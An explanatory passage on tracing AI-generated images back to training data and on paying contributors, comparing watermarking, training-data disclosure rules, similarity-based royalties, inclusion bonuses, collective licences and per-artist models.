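| Groups | ProMark | Best resemblance method |
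|---|---|---|
| 100 stock-image templates | 100% | 99.9% |
| 10 kinds of scene | 95.1% | 87.4% |
| 23 artists | 97.5% | 77.6% |
| 28 art styles | 98.1% | 60.8% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 83.1% | 62.8% |

These figures make ProMark look better than it is. The researchers took a picture held back from training, added the correct mark, then added noise and had the model restore the picture, so the model only had to preserve a mark already there. A better test used 10,000 new pictures from a model that takes a class label. The mark matched the requested class in 87.3% of them, compared with 50.2% for the best resemblance method.

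Accuracy falls as the number of groups grows. It was 82% with 65,536 groups of 24 images each, so nearly one credit in five would go to the wrong group. *Content ARCs* (2025), a proposal for managing content rights, says ProMark doesn't scale to billions of items. The marks also reduce image quality somewhat, raising the FID score from 13.3 to 17.6.

Asnani and colleagues call the method causal, but they never removed a group of training images to see whether the generated picture changed. A mark shows that the model learned to attach a certain pattern to a certain kind of picture. If two painters both paint harbours, a generated harbour might carry one painter's mark, and a model trained without that painter's work might make much the same harbour with the other's mark. ProMark could therefore work well on a model whose outputs are unattributable.

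ProMark also works with fine-tuning, so a developer could mark its copies of scraped works and train an existing model further, but this wouldn't trace what the model had already learned from unmarked pictures. The developer also has to choose the groups of images in advance, and Asnani and colleagues leave adding new ones to future research.

### Lists of training images

Writing on Kaptur, Melcher concludes that any useful record has to exist before training. He suggests dataset manifests, signed records of what a company licensed or took, and credentials attached to the files.

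A manifest is a list of the training files, ideally with the source, creator and licence of each. An artist could use it to find out for certain whether a work was in the training set, which membership inference can't do for a large model. It would also help an investigator group all the versions of a work for a removal test. But Melcher goes too far in suggesting that such records would give every payment scheme the information it needs, because a manifest shows who contributed to the model but not who contributed to a particular output.

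Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's AB 2013 requires a manifest. The EU requires providers of general-purpose AI models to complete and publish the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's rules are in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), and AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* contains the amended text.

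| Information | EU template | California |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones | Sources or owners of datasets |
| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content | Sources or owners of datasets |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and the type of media | Whether the developer bought or licensed the data |
| Number of images | One of three ranges | A number or a general range |
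| Copyright | Steps taken to respect opt-outs | Whether the data includes protected material |
| Individual works | Not required | Not required |

The EU duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office will not check whether a provider used a particular work. California's deadline for systems released since the start of 2022 was 1 January 2026, with exemptions for some security, aviation and defence systems.

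Suppose an illustrator shows her work on her own small website and on a large portfolio site. The EU summary might list the portfolio site, but she would learn only that the developer took something from it. Her own site would probably be too small to be listed. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped an unlisted site, but answering is voluntary. She might learn from the California documentation that the data includes copyrighted pictures, but that is true of almost any large scraped collection.

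Her best chance is that the developer names a public collection she can search, as Stability AI did with LAION. Even then, the developer may have used only part of it.

A stock photographer learns less, because the EU template shows only that a developer licensed some images. The Commission reasons that rights holders don't need the details because they are parties to the licences. That may be true of a picture agency, but not necessarily of the photographers who supply it.

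### One image and 100,000 contributors

A developer can pay a royalty for each output, dividing the revenue from a generated image according to how much each contributor's work influenced it. This requires tracing, but two other arrangements do not. The developer can pay an inclusion share to everyone whose work was in the training set, whatever the model generates. Under a collective licence, an organisation negotiates a fee for many owners' works and divides the money by agreed rules.

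Suppose 100,000 people contributed to a training set, and their combined share of the revenue from one generated image is 5 cents. If nobody's influence on the image is more than 10% above or below the average, an equal split pays each person 0.00005 cents, or 50 cents per million images. A royalty based on exact influence would be almost a flat share, paying each person between 45 and 55 cents per million images. If different people had above-average influence on different images, the totals would be even closer to 50 cents.

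Real scores contain errors, which make the case for a flat share stronger. Set the average influence to 1, and suppose that true influence varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.05, while the errors in the scores have a standard deviation of 1. For a contributor with score $s$, the best straight-line estimate of true influence is

$$1+\frac{0.05^2}{0.05^2+1^2}\,(s-1)$$

Someone with three times the average score would have an estimated influence of only 1.005 times the average, and should get 50.25 cents per million images instead of the average 50. Paying in proportion to the raw score would give that person $1.50, and almost all of the extra dollar would be due to error.

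A developer that wants payments to differ more can pay only the contributors whose works most resemble the output. If it pays the top 100, each gets 0.05 cents per image, or 1,000 times the equal share. This pays for resemblance rather than influence, since those 100 together supplied only about 0.1% of the influence. Over a million images the average contributor still earns 50 cents, but a photographer of sunsets who is in the top 100 for 10,000 images earns $5, and someone whose subjects nobody requests earns nothing.

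The example assumes that influence divides into shares, but the effects of removing contributors one at a time don't add up to the whole. *Shapley values* average a contributor's effect over every possible group of the others, so that the shares do add up. But nearly interchangeable contributors would still get nearly equal shares, and *Content ARCs* reports that Shapley values don't scale to billions of items.

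Near-copies are different, because a royalty for a reproduced portrait has a clear recipient.

### Bria's royalty for each output

Bria, an Israeli company that trains image generators only on licensed pictures, pays a royalty for each output. Bria's *Attribution Technology* describes a database of feature vectors for all the training images. When the model makes a picture, the system "searches for similarity patterns" between the picture and the database in composition, style, objects, texture, background and foreground. The search adds less than 50 milliseconds to generation. Bria pays for works that score above a threshold, and the money can reach individuals through a picture agency. Envato, for example, has said that it intends to pass on revenue to the creators of the matched items.

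Bria says that the system measures "which training content influenced the result", but a similarity search measures only resemblance. The same picture would produce the same matches whichever model had made it. In Dai and Gifford's experiments, similarity searches picked the wrong source more often as training sets grew. Bria searches only its own training images, so it avoids the common error of crediting a work that the model wasn't trained on.

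The company also says that "Catalog growth doesn't dilute earnings", because pay depends on influence, not catalogue size. If pay really followed the influence of single works, attribution decay would dilute earnings. Payment for resemblance can be diluted less, especially for an unusual work with few similar images, but probably not for common subjects. Digiday's *Startup debuts new AI models trained on Getty Images and other content* describes a 2023 demonstration in which the prompt "ocean sun" produced 621 training images to reward, while "blue rose" produced 100. If Bria doubled its catalogue with the same mix of subjects, about twice as many ocean pictures would share the same money.

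Bria defends its payments by saying that unique works earn more, contributors to common themes share the revenue, and identical outputs always lead to identical payments, which people can check by looking at the pictures. Its chief executive, Yair Adato, compared the system to Spotify's payments to musicians. But Bria has to infer which pictures influenced an output, whereas Spotify knows exactly which recording someone played.

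Paying by resemblance is easier to defend if contributors and the company have agreed on it as the rule. They can choose to reward pictures that match what customers ask for, and such a rule is quick and easy to audit. They should then describe it as payment for resemblance.

### Adobe's payment for inclusion

Adobe pays an annual bonus to contributors to its picture library, Adobe Stock, whose content it considered for training its Firefly image generators. According to Adobe (2026), the fourth bonus, on 17 September 2026, depended on how many items were considered for training in the 12 months to 2 June and how many licences were sold for those items in the same period. Adobe sets the amounts at its discretion and offers no opt-out. It says its existing terms permit the training, so it presents the bonus as an addition to what it owes.

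This scheme doesn't depend on tracing individual outputs, so it isn't undermined when attribution fails as training sets grow. Its weakness is that it bases part of the bonus on licence sales, which measure what customers buy and not what the model learns. The model may learn less from an ordinary picture that sells well than from an unusual one that nobody buys. If customers start generating pictures instead of licensing them, a contributor could lose both sales and part of the bonus.

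*Who Owns the Output?* (2025) reports that Shutterstock pays contributors 20% of the revenue from licensing its collection for AI training and lets them opt out. To do this, Shutterstock needs a record of whose images it licensed, but it does not need to trace outputs.

### When a fixed fee is better than a royalty

In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate attribution must be before it makes sense to base music royalties on it. They fine-tuned an audio generator on 22 artists' catalogues, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out one catalogue each time, and compared the results with two kinds of attribution score. Both kinds matched the ranking from retraining about equally well, but their scales differed about a thousandfold, so they would have led to very different payments.

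Their payment rule combines a fixed fee with a royalty on the revenue that the scores assign to a catalogue. They recommend a royalty rate of

$$\rho=\frac{I}{\alpha}$$

with limits at 0 and 1. Here $I$ measures how well the score tracks the catalogue's true contribution, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect guide, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly the artist prefers a steady income. The signal-to-noise ratio for the median artist was about 0.05. If the noise follows a bell curve, this gives $I=0.05/1.05\approx0.048$, and with $\alpha=2$ the royalty rate is about 2.4%. The artist would receive nearly all the money as a fixed fee.

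At most one of the 22 artists had scores precise enough to make a royalty the better choice. Tracing images from a large image generator would be harder, because this test had only 22 sources and each was a whole catalogue. The formula also assumes that someone wants payments to follow contributions. Zhang and colleagues show that a company concerned only with its own profit would always choose a fixed fee, because it would otherwise have to compensate artists for the risk of an uncertain royalty.

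Developers may also be able to lower the scores. In experiments with a small language model, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026, *FU-AUTHOR*) used further training to cut authors' payments under one influence score by 62.5%, while the model still wrote in their styles.

A collective licence avoids these problems by setting the price for the whole group, which has most of the influence. The organisation still has to divide the money. The law firm Venable (2026) says music markets already do this with samples, proxies, reporting thresholds and negotiated rules, an approach it calls imperfect but workable. An illustrators' organisation could divide a fee by the number of works each person has in a manifest, but without a limit this would reward people who upload many similar pictures.

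### One model for each artist

Some companies avoid tracing by training a separate model for each artist and paying the artist when it is used. Tess.Design, a marketplace that the video-editing company Kapwing opened in May 2024, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on each artist's work and gave the artist half the revenue from that model. Tess.Design closed in January 2026, and its *Learnings from Paying Artists Royalties for AI-Generated Art* explains why. The marketplace had earned $12,172 in 20 months and paid $18,000 in advances, and no artist's royalties exceeded the advance. Only 6.5% of the 325 artists it contacted had joined.

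The payment method worked because it is easy to count how often customers use a model, but demand was too low. Potential customers worried about unresolved copyright cases, and many artists objected to AI on principle. Bria's *Artfair* now offers a similar arrangement. It pays founding artists 70% of the revenue from commercial use of their models, and later members 50%.

Only the fine-tuning could be traced to one consenting artist, although Tess described every image that way. Stable Diffusion had already been trained on millions of other people's pictures, and Tess did not pay those people. Artfair's base models use licensed pictures, so the contributors of those pictures could receive an inclusion share while the individual artist receives a royalty for each use.
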